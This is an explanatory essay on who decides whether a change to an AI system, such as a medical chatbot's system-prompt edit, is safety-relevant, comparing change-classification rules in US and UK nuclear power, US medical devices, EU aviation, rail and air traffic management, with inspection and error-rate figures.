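# Who decides whether a change to an AI system is safety-relevant

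## What is decided when a change is classified?

Change control is an organisation's procedure for proposing, classifying, assessing, approving and recording changes to a system it already runs. Drug makers, air traffic services, weapons builders and software companies all use some form of it, because tests a system passed last year are weak evidence about it after forty changes. *Change Management*, a poster by Hughes on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, quotes the definition from an international guideline on pharmaceutical quality: "a systematic approach to proposing, evaluating, approving, implementing and reviewing changes".

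That definition leaves out a step that procedures usually include in practice. Few organisations can fully test, review and report every change, so someone first separates the changes that could affect safety from those that could not. This classification determines how much testing, review and reporting each change gets, and whoever makes it holds classification authority. Regulated industries mostly let the system's operator decide first. AI developers frequently update their models and the software around them, and each update has to be classified.

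A hypothetical company offers the public a chatbot that answers health questions, using a language model rented from a larger developer. Before every conversation, the company gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not see. One line reads, "If in doubt, advise the user to see a doctor." Users complain that the chatbot nags, and a product manager wants to replace the line with "Keep answers short, and do not repeat advice to see a doctor." The change may be a matter of tone, but it may also mean that a man who mistakes his chest pain for indigestion is no longer told to have it checked.

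### From proposal to record

The edit goes through six steps. The product manager proposes it in writing and gives the reason for it. Someone then classifies it as routine or safety-relevant, meaning that it could affect safety enough to need more scrutiny. Clinicians and testers assess the edit by comparing the assistant's answers under the new prompt with its answers under the baseline, the version that the company last assessed. A named person or a board decides whether to approve it. Engineers release the new prompt to the public, and the company files a record of what changed, why, and who approved it.

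Published procedures differ in what they call classification and when it happens. The US Department of Defense's *Configuration Management* (1992), a standard for military contracts, made it the second of eight steps, before any review or evaluation. (The Department was phasing the standard out by 1997, according to EverySpec's *Configuration Management Guidance*.) *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, 2022) proposed a six-step procedure for changes to Britain's safety scheme for self-driving vehicles. No step is called classification, but an official called the change manager classifies each change by deciding how strictly the procedure applies to it, and may relax the procedure where the effects look clear and minor. In CSF Tools' *CM-3*, a copy of a US government security control for information systems, the organisation first decides which types of change it will control at all.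 If the company's rules count only a new model as a change, nobody classifies the prompt edit, because it never enters the procedure.

Later checks can catch mistakes made at most of the other steps. Assessors can catch a careless proposal, and an approver can send back a thin assessment. But wrongly classifying a change as routine removes the checks that would have followed. Once the company classifies the edit as a change in tone, no clinician reads the new answers about chest pain, even though that is the only review likely to show that the edit changed more than tone.

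Statisticians call data with this kind of gap selectively labelled. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender that learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, so it never finds out which refusals were mistakes. Medical testing is a closer parallel. Doctors send only some patients for a definitive test, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that researchers have long known that estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be wrong when they are based only on those patients. An untested patient may still be ill, and may come back. Similarly, a change that the company wrongly judged routine goes live and can do harm, but to discover the mistake, someone has to connect one user's late diagnosis with one line in a prompt.

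A later checker can only sample classification decisions that were recorded, and the record tends to be thinnest for routine changes. Perren concedes that a relaxed procedure produces less documentation. Bradley, in *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs*, wants people to record even a decision not to retest, noting what changed, why it looked low-impact and who decided.

### Two errors with unequal costs

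A change can be under-classified, meaning a safety-relevant change is treated as routine (a miss), or over-classified, meaning a routine change is treated as safety-relevant (a false alarm). *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with AI in government agencies, argues that requiring full procedure for every minor adjustment would freeze deployment, but that an update that significantly alters a system's behaviour can amount to a new rule that never went through public comment.

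How sure a classifier should be before calling a change routine depends on the harm a review could prevent and the cost of a needless review. Let p be the chance that the edit is safety-relevant, M the harm that a review would prevent if it is, and F the cost of a needless review. Review is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M). Suppose a needless review costs the company £20,000 in clinicians' time and delay, and a miss does £2 million of harm that a review would have prevented. The threshold is then just under 1%, so a classifier who is 97% sure that the edit concerns only tone should still send it for assessment. If reviewers would catch only half of such problems, M halves and the threshold doubles to about 2%. For a corrected spelling mistake, p may be one in ten thousand, which is too low to justify a review.

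False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, because nobody checks the edits that aren't sent for assessment. Suppose the company makes 200 prompt edits in a year and sends 20 for assessment, which finds that 8 matter for safety and 12 do not. Suppose also that 9 of the other 180 matter, though nobody knows it. The sorting has caught only 8 of the 17 edits that matter, but the company's records show 12 false alarms and no misses. A manager who judges the sorting by those records will conclude that it catches every dangerous edit and wastes effort on harmless ones, and will be tempted to send fewer edits for assessment.

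Running at least a small test on every change reduces the chance of missing a safety-relevant one. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for businesses, recommends a separate evaluation run for each prompt edit before release, because small differences in wording can produce meaningfully different behaviour. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI in robots and other physical machines, allows targeted tests for minor changes and reserves re-evaluation of the system for larger ones. Under either approach, a change classified as routine still gets some testing, though less than other changes.

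*RADE* (2026) supplies a simple statistic for such a test:

D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

Here x is a request from a fixed test set, and g is the type of outcome that a version of the system gives it, such as answering, declining or handing over to a human. D is the share of requests whose outcome type changes between versions. If the company replays 1,000 stored questions and 14 that used to go to a nurse now get a direct answer, D is 1.4%. The new outcomes may be better, but the company now knows which 14 to read. If both versions answer the question about chest pain and only the new one omits the warning, as in the example, D does not change because the outcome type is the same. *RADE* therefore pairs D with a score for whether the answers are correct. Whoever chooses the test questions holds part of the authority to classify changes.

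### The parts that can change

An AI product is more than its model, and the company can alter any of these parts:

- Weights are the numbers that the model learned in training. New weights make a different model, and *AI Assurance* advises retesting every prompt against it, since it may interpret the same instructions differently.
- Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as transcripts from a nurses' telephone line. It can be awkward to undo. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that changes to embedded layers require restoring a saved copy of the full model, whereas a separate add-on module simply comes out.
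- The system prompt is plain text. An edit leaves every weight as it was and takes a minute.
- Tools are outside functions that the model can call, such as a drug-interaction checker or a booking system.
- Retrieval data are the documents that the system looks up while answering. A new edition of a clinical guideline can alter the advice although no engineer has touched the software.
- Safety filters are separate programs that screen questions and answers, for instance about overdoses. Moving a filter's threshold changes what gets through.
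- Computation used per answer is how much work the model may do before it replies. Cutting it saves money and may cost accuracy. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes the computing resources available when a model runs among the things that a risk assessment should consider.

*Update Opacity* (2026) adds changes on the human side, such as in how staff oversee the system. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effects, because small alterations to an AI system can have wide ones. Effects are also harder to trace when changes are combined. A company that moves to a new model and rewrites its prompt on the same day cannot easily tell which change altered the answers, so *AI Assurance* recommends validating the new model with the old prompts first.

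Some changes come from outside the medical-advice company. The developer that rents out the model may release a new version that nobody at the company proposed. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that the release is not a change event inside the customer's institution, so ordinary change control would miss it, even though it invalidates the baseline. The paper proposes suspending the affected AI agent until it passes validation again, with no waivers for agents in the top two tiers.

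### Four questions in one

Someone who asks who decides whether a change is safety-relevant may be asking what the criterion is, who applies it first, who hears about the result, or who can revise it. The 1992 military standard covered each separately. Its criterion was a written list of factors, including safety, cost to the Government and delivery dates. A change that affected any of them was Class I, and any other change was Class II. The contractor classified each change first. Class I changes went to the Government for approval. For Class II changes in production, the contractor normally had to get the Government's agreement on the class before or at release, and bore the whole risk of going ahead before the answer came. Disputes over the class went to the Government "for final decision". Department of Defense officials therefore looked at changes that a contractor had called routine,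 which would include any safety-relevant changes the contractor had missed.

Criteria can classify a change by the component it modifies or by its effect on the system's behaviour. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes both for AI models. Any modification of a system prompt, filter, tool or similar component would require disclosure. A measured drift in behaviour would require documentation, and a large shift in capability or in what the model refuses would require full re-evaluation. A clerk could apply the component criterion to the product manager's edit. The behavioural criteria come closer to what matters for safety, but they take more work, because someone has to test the model, and so do part of the assessment, before classifying the change.

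When the criteria do not settle how to class a change, the default applies. The US Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring of EIA-649-1* (2015) lists more than twenty grounds for classing a change as major and requires the supplier to class any other change as minor. (The same clause limits minor changes to administrative and documentary corrections, so it is unclear how to class a substantive change that meets none of the grounds.) The European Commission has consulted on a draft annex about AI in drug manufacturing that sets a stricter default. QbD Group's *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22* summarises it as requiring retesting after a change unless the manufacturer justifies limiting or omitting it. A product manager who finds that no criterion fits the prompt edit can release it under the American rule, but has to write down why no test is necessary under the draft European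 one.

People can be told about a change without getting to decide on it. Under the EU rule reproduced in EUROCONTROL's *Notification* (2019), an air navigation provider notifies the authority of a planned change to its functional system and informs any other providers the change affects. The authority then decides whether to review the provider's argument for the change. The other providers can prepare for the change or complain about it, but they don't get to make that decision. Similarly, a hospital that links to the medical-advice assistant might get an email about the new prompt but have no power over it.

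### Three meanings of "final"

The invented company's medical director may have final authority within the company to decide whether the prompt edit is routine. Colleagues could not then change the decision, but a regulator or court still might. Under the military standard, the final authority lay outside the contractor.

A decision can also be final because no outsider may reopen it. Such a decision is called "unreviewable". The company's classification of the prompt edit would be unreviewable only if a statute made it conclusive and barred regulators, courts and auditors from reopening it. The company cannot make its own classification unreviewable, because its rules don't bind regulators or courts.

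Far more often, a change is open to review but nobody reviews it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2019) says that in some domains the CAA assesses only some of the safety cases that providers write for their changes. It may select them by risk, which combines the danger of the change with the likelihood that the safety case contains errors. A low-risk case is unlikely to be reviewed, and the provider may go ahead once it has followed its own approved procedure. This is a sensible use of scarce inspectors as long as the risk grade is right. If the grade is too low, the provider's own check is the last one before release, just as it would be if the law forbade review, although the CAA can still review the case a year later.

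## Who decides in nuclear power, medical devices, aviation and rail?

In five of the six arrangements described here, the company that wants to make a change is also the first to classify it. In the sixth, European air traffic management, the authority classifies the change. Companies in the other five have different amounts of freedom, depending on what they must show before they may treat a change as routine, and on whether the regulator learns of that decision before the change takes effect, long afterwards or not at all.

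### US nuclear power: screen, then evaluate

An American nuclear plant's licence is based on its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it would withstand a set of accidents. The operator keeps the report up to date, and the current version is the baseline for any change. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, sets out when the operator may depart from that baseline without first asking the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to amend the licence. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) describes the process in four steps: applicability review, screening, evaluation, and documentation and reporting.

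In the applicability review, plant staff check whether the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. If it would, the operator has to apply for a licence amendment and the remaining steps are unnecessary. Staff also check whether a more specific rule governs the change, such as the rule for changes to the plant's security plan.

In screening, staff ask whether the change could adversely affect a design function, meaning something that the safety analysis relies on a piece of equipment to do. The size of the effect is irrelevant at this stage. If a replacement pump takes 31 seconds to reach full flow and the old one took 30, the change goes on to evaluation even if every engineer at the plant thinks the extra second is harmless. A change with both good and bad effects also goes on to evaluation. So does a change for which the operator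 cannot rule out an adverse effect, according to the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a manual for its inspectors.

Size does matter in the evaluation, which the operator carries out in writing. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

1. more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident that the safety analysis report covers;
2. more than minimally increase the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety;
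3. more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident;
4. more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make possible an accident of a different type from any in the report;
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel;
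8. depart from a method of calculation on which the report's safety analysis relies.

An operator can meet the eighth criterion without changing any equipment, by redoing an old calculation with a computer model that the NRC has not approved for that purpose. If none of the eight criteria applies, the operator makes the change and keeps the written evaluation. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a report summarising its evaluations.

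Most proposals are screened out before evaluation. According to the NRC manual, the rule does not require screening. It is an industry method, endorsed by the NRC, for showing that a proposal needs no evaluation. One weakness is that screening can miss indirect effects. For example, the safety analysis report may describe a pump without mentioning its bearings, so a search for "bearings" finds nothing, although worse bearings can stop the pump.

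NRC staff told the agency's Office of the Inspector General that the guidance also does not clearly define a "more than minimal" increase. One inspector with over ten years' experience had gone back to the original rulemaking papers to find out what it meant. The NRC branch in charge of the process, however, considered the guidance the best in existence.

The NRC can overrule an operator, but normally only after the change is in place. Its inspectors read a sample of evaluations, screenings and applicability reviews. In one case the auditors describe, an operator proposed a flood outlet device that would affect equipment for shutting the reactor down safely. The operator's staff screened the proposal and concluded that it needed no evaluation, and NRC inspectors later reviewed the records and agreed. Operators must also send in reports every two years, but NRC managers told the auditors that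 the agency would stop reviewing them in October 2016 because inspections gave enough oversight.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would let an operator use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase under either of the first two criteria is minimal. Such an assessment models how often failures would combine into a serious accident. It would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC must have accepted it in an earlier application. An operator could also switch calculation methods without asking first, as long as the NRC had approved its programme for establishing that such methods are credible.

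The NRC reasonably objects that the present rule makes operators seek permission to use better models than the ones in their original reports. But the 1999 version of the rule kept the eighth criterion tight so that the NRC would see any new method that might reduce the safety margins behind its licensing decision. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve the operator's checking programme and leave individual methods to the operator. Public comments were due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that he wanted the Commission to consider a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

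### UK nuclear power: supposing the change is botched

British nuclear sites work under licence condition 22, which is far shorter than the American rule and contains no criteria for sorting changes. It requires the licensee to make "adequate arrangements" for controlling any modification that may affect safety, and to classify modifications "according to their safety significance". The licensee therefore writes and applies its own classification scheme. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can require the licensee to submit any part of the scheme for approval. Once ONR has approved a part, the licensee may not change it without ONR's agreement. ONR can also require its consent before a modification moves from one stage to the next, and can order the licensee to halt a modification.

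Most of the detail is in ONR's guide for inspectors, *LC22*, reissued in April 2026. It describes four categories that a company's scheme may use, which grade a change by what could happen if it were faulty. Category 1/A covers any proposal that, "if poorly conceived or executed, could substantially increase radiological risk". Category 2/B covers those that could cause a significant but less serious increase. A proposal belongs in Category 4/D, the lowest, only if it could not affect nuclear safety even if it were badly designed or carried out. This test is guidance, since the licence condition refers only to safety significance, but inspectors are to consider it when they check a company's classifications.

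Grading a change by its expected effect can give a different answer from ONR's approach, which grades it by the harm it could cause if it went wrong. Suppose a plant replaces a worn control card with a newer model that engineers expect to be more reliable. Judged by its expected effect, the job is routine or even an improvement. Under ONR's approach, the company works out what would happen if the new card arrived with the wrong settings or a fitter installed it badly. If the card controls emergency cooling, the job goes into a high category although nobody expects trouble. Inspectors also check that the company has worked from the unmitigated consequence, meaning the harm that would follow if no safety system limited it.

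The American criteria mostly concern how much a change would alter the plant's risk, so the operator has to judge how likely various failures become. Grading a change this way requires estimates of two quantities from the earlier calculation for the medical-advice company: p, the chance that the change matters for safety, and M, the harm that a review would prevent. ONR's approach relies mainly on M, which is sensible because p is the harder of the two to know before anyone has assessed the change, whereas M depends largely on what the altered part does. The product manager who shortened the chatbot's answers could honestly say that the edit concerned only tone. If the company's rules required the manager to consider what a badly worded edit to that line could do, the manager would think of chest pain immediately.

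This approach over-classifies many changes, since sound changes to important equipment go into a high category along with unsound ones. ONR allows some relief at existing plants with proven safety systems, where a company's scheme may give limited credit for systems that the modification clearly does not affect. The guide is also less strict about Category 3/C, which covers minor modifications. A modification may qualify in "one of the following ways", the first of which is to have minor or no consequences for safety. Read literally, this lets a company put a change in Category 3/C because of its expected effect.

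A company can also get a lower category by splitting a large modification into small ones, and ONR tells its inspectors to look for this. ONR's *LC 22* (2022), the earlier and fuller edition, includes a separate step in which the company ratifies the category after preparing and verifying its safety documents. The company makes its first classification before anyone has analysed the proposal, and ratification lets it correct that classification before the work starts.

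A modification's category determines whether ONR hears about it. Category 1/A modifications usually need ONR's approval beforehand, the company informs ONR about Category 2/B modifications, and Category 3/C modifications should not normally reach ONR. If a modification is wrongly placed in Category 3/C, ONR will therefore probably find out only if an inspector happens to pick it from the company's list.

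### US medical devices: the letter to file

Many medical devices reach the American market through a 510(k), a notification in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If the manufacturer later changes the device, it decides whether the change requires a new 510(k). Under 21 CFR 807.81, it must submit one at least 90 days before the changed device goes on the market if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or is a major change in intended use.

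For software, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* (2017) provides a flowchart. It is guidance and does not bind anyone, but a manufacturer that ignores it will have some explaining to do. The manufacturer works through these questions in order:

- Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, it needs no new notification.
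- Does the change only bring the device back to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, it needs no new notification.
- Does the change create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not effectively control, or does it require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, the manufacturer should submit.
- Could the change significantly affect how the device performs the clinical task it is for? If so, the manufacturer should submit.

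The guidance then discusses changes that are hard to classify, such as alterations to a core algorithm or code rewrites meant to leave behaviour unchanged. If nothing indicates that a new notification is needed, the manufacturer documents the change and its reasons for not submitting one, and keeps the document in its own records. People in the industry call this a letter to file.

Suppose a company sells software that finds irregular heartbeats in recordings from a wristband. A patch that only closes a security hole exits the flowchart at the first question. A bug fix that makes the software run without crashing, as its specification always required, exits at the second. A new threshold that reduces false alarms reaches the third and fourth questions, because it may also cause the software to miss real irregularities. The company might still conclude that the effect on performance is not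 significant, in which case it records this change in a letter to file too.

Under the guidance, a manufacturer that decides not to submit should then run its usual verification and validation tests, and reconsider the decision if the results are unexpected. This check resembles ONR's ratification step, except that the manufacturer's own tests may be the only prompt to reconsider.

A manufacturer that alters a medical device compares it with the version the FDA most recently cleared, rather than the version it currently sells, so small changes made since the last clearance count together. In US nuclear power the baseline moves, because 10 CFR 50.59 treats the safety analysis report as including the results of earlier evaluations. An operator could in principle make several changes, each with a minimal effect relative to the updated baseline, whose combined effect would be more than minimal.

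A manufacturer that concludes a change is not significant records it in a letter to file, which the FDA does not routinely receive. FDA inspectors can ask to read these letters at the manufacturer's premises. If the FDA disagrees with the manufacturer, it can treat the altered device as being sold without clearance and take enforcement action, but by then patients may have been using the device for years. A manufacturer that is unsure about a change can ask the FDA beforehand. Manufacturers do not need to submit again for changes within a plan that the FDA has already authorised.

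### EU aviation: a licence to classify

European aviation rules, by contrast, treat a change to an aircraft design as major unless it qualifies as minor. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves a design by issuing a type certificate, and rules called Part 21 govern changes to it. Point 21.A.91, reproduced with the official guidance in EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on mass, balance, structural strength, reliability or any other characteristic that affects airworthiness. A designer who cannot tell whether a change meets this definition therefore has no grounds for calling it minor.

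People can still disagree about what counts as "appreciable", so the guidance lists seven conditions that each point to a major change. For example, a change is major if it alters the aircraft's operating limitations, if the designer wants to show compliance by a method that EASA has not previously accepted for such a change, or if the change affects a function whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. This last condition is similar to ONR's approach because it depends on how serious the function's failure could be, not on how likely the change is to cause that failure.

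Aviation treats small software edits even more strictly. Engineers assign software a level based on how severe the effects of its failure would be, with Level A the highest. If a failure would have at least major effects, any change to the executable code of Level A or B software is a major change, however short, unless it only gives a parameter a new value within a range the designer has already verified. A change to Level C code is major only if it is deep.

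Under point 21.A.95, either EASA or an approved design organisation acting within its privileges may classify and approve minor changes. An approved design organisation is a company that holds a design approval from the regulator, with terms that record which decisions the company may take itself. To handle minor changes, it needs one privilege to classify them and another to approve them, and both must cover the technical area in question (EASA, 2019). The UK has kept the same two privileges in its own law, set out in the CAA's *21.A.263 Privileges*. A British company that wants the classification privilege should write its own classification procedure, following the CAA's *AMC No 1 to 21.A.263(c)(1)*. The regulator therefore approves the company and its procedure, and the company then classifies each change without asking the regulator.

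When an approved company considers a change minor, it applies the criteria, records its reasons, shows that the altered design still meets the certification requirements, and approves the change itself. It keeps the supporting data and hands them over if EASA asks during its continuing surveillance of the company. The file should contain as much detail as if EASA were approving the change. A company without these privileges applies to EASA, which decides.

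Companies used to send major changes to EASA routinely. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) let approved companies certify certain major changes themselves, citing experience with the existing privileges and the aim of reducing the administrative burden. Major changes still face more demanding requirements, but they no longer always need approval from someone outside the company.

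Companies should ask EASA to clarify doubtful cases. This is guidance, not law, and it helps only when the company notices that a case is doubtful. The guidance is stricter about lowering a change's class. If the criteria make a change major and the company thinks that is excessive, a company following the guidance cannot reclassify the change itself. It can ask EASA for a lower class, and EASA may take responsibility for the reclassification.

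The guidance also expressly reserves EASA's right to review a minor change and reclassify it as major if a later airworthiness directive (an order to correct an unsafe condition) makes the change compulsory. For other minor changes, EASA relies on its surveillance of the company, so it sees the classification only afterwards, if at all.

### EU rail: an independent assessor, if the company thinks one is needed

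Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013 sets out how European railways assess the risks of a change. The proposer, usually a train operator or the company that runs the track, makes the first decision. Unless the member state has its own rule on what counts as significant, the proposer starts by considering whether the change has any effect on safety. If it has none, the regulation's risk management process does not apply.

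If the change affects safety, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether it is significant, based on six criteria. The first is the credible worst case if the system fails, taking account of safety barriers outside that system. The second and third are how novel the change is, either to the railway sector or to the company, and how complex it is. The fourth and fifth are whether the company can monitor the change and step in throughout the system's life, and whether it can go back to the old system. The sixth is additionality, which means considering the change together with recent safety-related changes that the company judged not significant.

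Suppose a train operator wants new door-control software for an existing fleet. In the credible worst case, a door opens at speed, which counts heavily towards treating the change as significant. The software is common elsewhere but new to this operator, which also counts towards significance. Staff can monitor every door fault from a control room and reload the old version overnight, which counts against it. The regulation sets no weights or threshold for these factors, so two competent engineers could reach different conclusions and each justify theirs reasonably.

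The decision determines whether anyone independent reviews the work. If the change is significant, the proposer has to carry out the full risk management process, and an independent assessment body checks how it did so and what it found. The proposer still decides how to take account of the assessor's report, but it has to justify and document any disagreement with it. For a change that is not significant, the proposer relies on its own safety management system and records the reasons for its decision.

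The worst-case criterion resembles ONR's test but is less strict, because a rail company may count barriers outside the system it is changing, whereas ONR starts from the harm that would occur with no safety systems at all. Additionality deals with the same problem as ONR's warning about splitting a modification and the FDA's fixed baseline, but it depends more than either on someone at the company remembering which earlier changes it let through.

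Under the regulation, the national safety authority does not approve a railway company's significance decision in advance. Companies summarise these decisions in their annual safety reports, and the authority can question individual decisions during supervision. Some changes also need the authorities' permission under other railway laws, and the question of significance may come up then.

### European air traffic management: notify everything, review some

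Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, air traffic providers in the EU must notify the regulator of every planned change to their functional system, which includes equipment, software, procedures and staff. This duty, described earlier, applies even to changes the provider considers routine.

The authority has some discretion over which changes to review, but it must use specific, documented criteria. These must lead to a review whenever the likelihood that the argument is complex or unfamiliar to the provider, combined with the severity of the possible consequences, is significant. The authority may well let a provider that has replaced five radars replace a sixth without a review, but it is more likely to review the provider's first remotely operated control tower.

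If the authority chooses to review a change, the provider may put into service only the parts for which the authority has approved the argument. If the authority declines to review it, the provider still completes its own safety assessment and then goes ahead. If the details of the change alter materially after notification, the provider has to tell the authority, which can reconsider.

The main advantage of this model is that the authority has a list of the changes it did not review. It can sample them later, or examine one after an incident. The FDA has no such list for letters to file. Notification also lets the authority decide which changes to review while it can still prevent harm, and the authority does not share the provider's interest in a quick release.

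The provider still has some influence over which changes the authority reviews. The authority bases its choice on the provider's notification, so a description that makes an unfamiliar change sound familiar may keep it from review. The provider also decides whether something is a change to the functional system or ordinary upkeep, and the authority is not notified of upkeep, so it cannot select it for review. Someone at the authority also has to read every notification, which is manageable for radars and control towers but would be much harder for a product that changes several times a day.

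### The six arrangements side by side

The table describes the usual case.

| Arrangement | First classifier | Default class | Who is told | Who can overrule, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear (10 CFR 50.59) | Plant operator | Full evaluation, unless the operator can conclude there is no adverse effect | NRC, through summaries of evaluations at least every 24 months | NRC, usually at a later inspection; before the change if it needs a licence amendment |
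| UK nuclear (licence condition 22) | Site licensee, under its own scheme | None in the licence condition; under the guidance, the lowest category only if a faulty change could not affect nuclear safety | ONR, for the higher categories | ONR, at any time; it can halt the work |
| US medical devices (21 CFR 807.81) | Manufacturer | None in the regulation; in practice a letter to file unless the manufacturer finds the change significant | Nobody outside the company, for a letter to file | FDA, usually after the altered device is on sale |
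| EU aircraft design (Part 21) | Approved design organisation within its privileges; otherwise EASA | Major | EASA, on request, for minor changes that the company approves itself | EASA, beforehand if the company consults it; otherwise during surveillance |
| EU rail (Regulation 402/2013) | Proposer of the change | None; expert judgement on six criteria | National safety authority, in summary, once a year; an independent assessor if the change is significant | National safety authority, usually during later supervision |
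| EU air traffic management (Regulation 2017/373) | Authority, once the provider has notified it | None; the authority must review where complexity or unfamiliarity and severity are significant in combination | Authority, of every planned change to the functional system; other affected providers | Authority, before the change enters service if it chooses to review |

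## How often are changes put in the wrong class?

The published figures support some rough estimates but do not give an error rate for any of these industries. In American nuclear power, inspectors recorded a failing in about 3% of the items they examined between 2013 and 2017. For American medical devices, the only figures are counts of the FDA's public objections. Researchers who reclassified items in software records found far more error and disagreement, although the consequences of a wrong classification were usually less serious.

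### 49,000 decisions a year

In 2015 NRC staff estimated how often nuclear operators use 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on changes made without prior permission, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General published the estimates in its 2016 audit. Operators carried out about 475 screenings per reactor each year, and about 5 led to a full evaluation. Nationwide, that came to about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year. The rule's criteria alone led to about one licence amendment per site every ten years, so a site with two reactors would go through some 9,500 screenings and 100 evaluations for each amendment.

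About 99 in 100 proposals go no further than screening, so how often changes are misclassified depends almost entirely on how accurate screening is. The estimates can't show whether screening is accurate, because they would look the same whether most proposals at a plant were harmless or staff habitually let doubtful ones through without further review.

Screening is meant to send changes with even tiny adverse effects on to evaluation, so the 99 in 100 evaluations that end without an amendment don't show that operators over-classify. Those evaluations are false alarms only if "safety-relevant" means serious enough to need the NRC's permission.

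### What inspectors record

The NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019) gives five years of results from the agency's routine inspection of changes. A finding is a failing by the operator that inspectors consider serious enough to record.

| Year | Items examined | Findings | Findings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 797 | 22 | 2.8% |
| 2014 | 658 | 11 | 1.7% |
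| 2015 | 680 | 29 | 4.3% |
| 2016 | 780 | 26 | 3.3% |
| 2017 | 461 | 6 | 1.3% |

Inspectors examined 3,376 items in all and recorded 94 findings, or 2.8%. Until 2017 the items included plant modifications as well as screenings and evaluations, so some findings may concern the engineering rather than the classification. In 2016, inspectors examined at most 1.6% of that year's 49,000 screenings and evaluations.

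None of the findings ranked above the lowest grade of significance that the NRC formally records. That is only partly reassuring. *Proposed Transformational Changes to Nuclear Regulatory Commission Engineering Inspections* (Isom, 2018) reports an NRC working group's view that some low-ranked findings from engineering inspections would have ranked higher if inspectors had not caught the problem before a component failed.

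The results also varied greatly between the NRC's four regions. In 2013 inspectors recorded findings for 0.3% of items in Region I and 5.8% in Region III. Region III's plants are unlikely to have made nineteen times as many mistakes as Region I's. Inspection time doesn't explain the gap either, because Region IV spent less time on each item than Region I that year and still recorded findings for 4.9%. Inspectors may have disagreed about what was worth recording. NRC staff told the inspector general's auditors that the agency had not clearly communicated the threshold for treating such a failing as more than minor.

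In 2017 the NRC cut the time for this inspection from two weeks to one and moved plant modifications to a different inspection. The share of items with findings fell by more than half. Regional staff blamed the shorter time, saying it was difficult to inspect effectively in one week. The new mix of items may also have contributed. Operators could have been making as many mistakes as before.

The NRC has since reduced the number of screenings its inspectors must read. Its procedure for inspections from 2017 (NRC, 2016) called for inspectors to review 18 to 37 evaluations, screenings or applicability reviews every three years. The NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025) required them to review at least seven evaluations or screenings per site every four years. A site with one reactor makes about 1,900 screenings in that time. Since July 2026, the NRC's *Engineering Safety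 Performance Inspection* (2026) has provided for 175 to 210 hours of engineering inspection per site every three years. Inspectors may spend some of that time on screenings, but the procedure sets no minimum number to review.

### Millstone: an error that came to light after a blackout

On 25 May 2014 both operating reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut shut down automatically and lost grid power, leaving the plant dependent on its emergency supply. NRC inspectors traced part of the problem to December 2012, when the operator, Dominion, removed a system that protected the plant's grid connection when transmission lines failed. Dominion's staff had screened the removal and concluded that it needed no full evaluation.

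In its 2015 notice of violation, *Millstone Power Station Units 2 and 3*, the NRC concluded that Dominion should have evaluated the removal of the system and obtained a licence amendment first. The NRC graded the violation at Severity Level III, one level more severe than anything in the five years of routine results. It considered a $70,000 fine but decided not to propose one. Both reactors would have been protected against losing the grid in this way if the system had still been in place or the plant had limited its output.

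The wrong classification stood for 17 months, until a blackout exposed it. Without the blackout, the proposal might have stayed on file as correctly screened out.

Dominion then applied for permission, and the NRC's *Millstone Power Station, Unit Nos. 2 and 3* (2016) approved the removal, so a misclassified change can still be acceptable. But the approval added a limit on how long the plant could run at high output with one of its four transmission lines out of service, and no such limit was in place when the lines failed in 2014. The missing review therefore mattered, yet an error count that included only changes the regulator would have refused would leave Millstone out.

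### Warning letters about medical devices

When the FDA believes that a company has seriously broken the rules, it may send a warning letter and publish it. In July 2026 Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, used AI to classify every letter in the FDA's online database. *A note too far* (Innolitics, 2026) reports 3,612 different letters on all subjects, of which 263 concerned medical devices. In 64, by its count, the FDA rejected a manufacturer's decision that a change needed no new submission. Software was involved in 14 of those. In 11, the company had changed the code or firmware, and in the other 3 it had only expanded its claims about what the software did.

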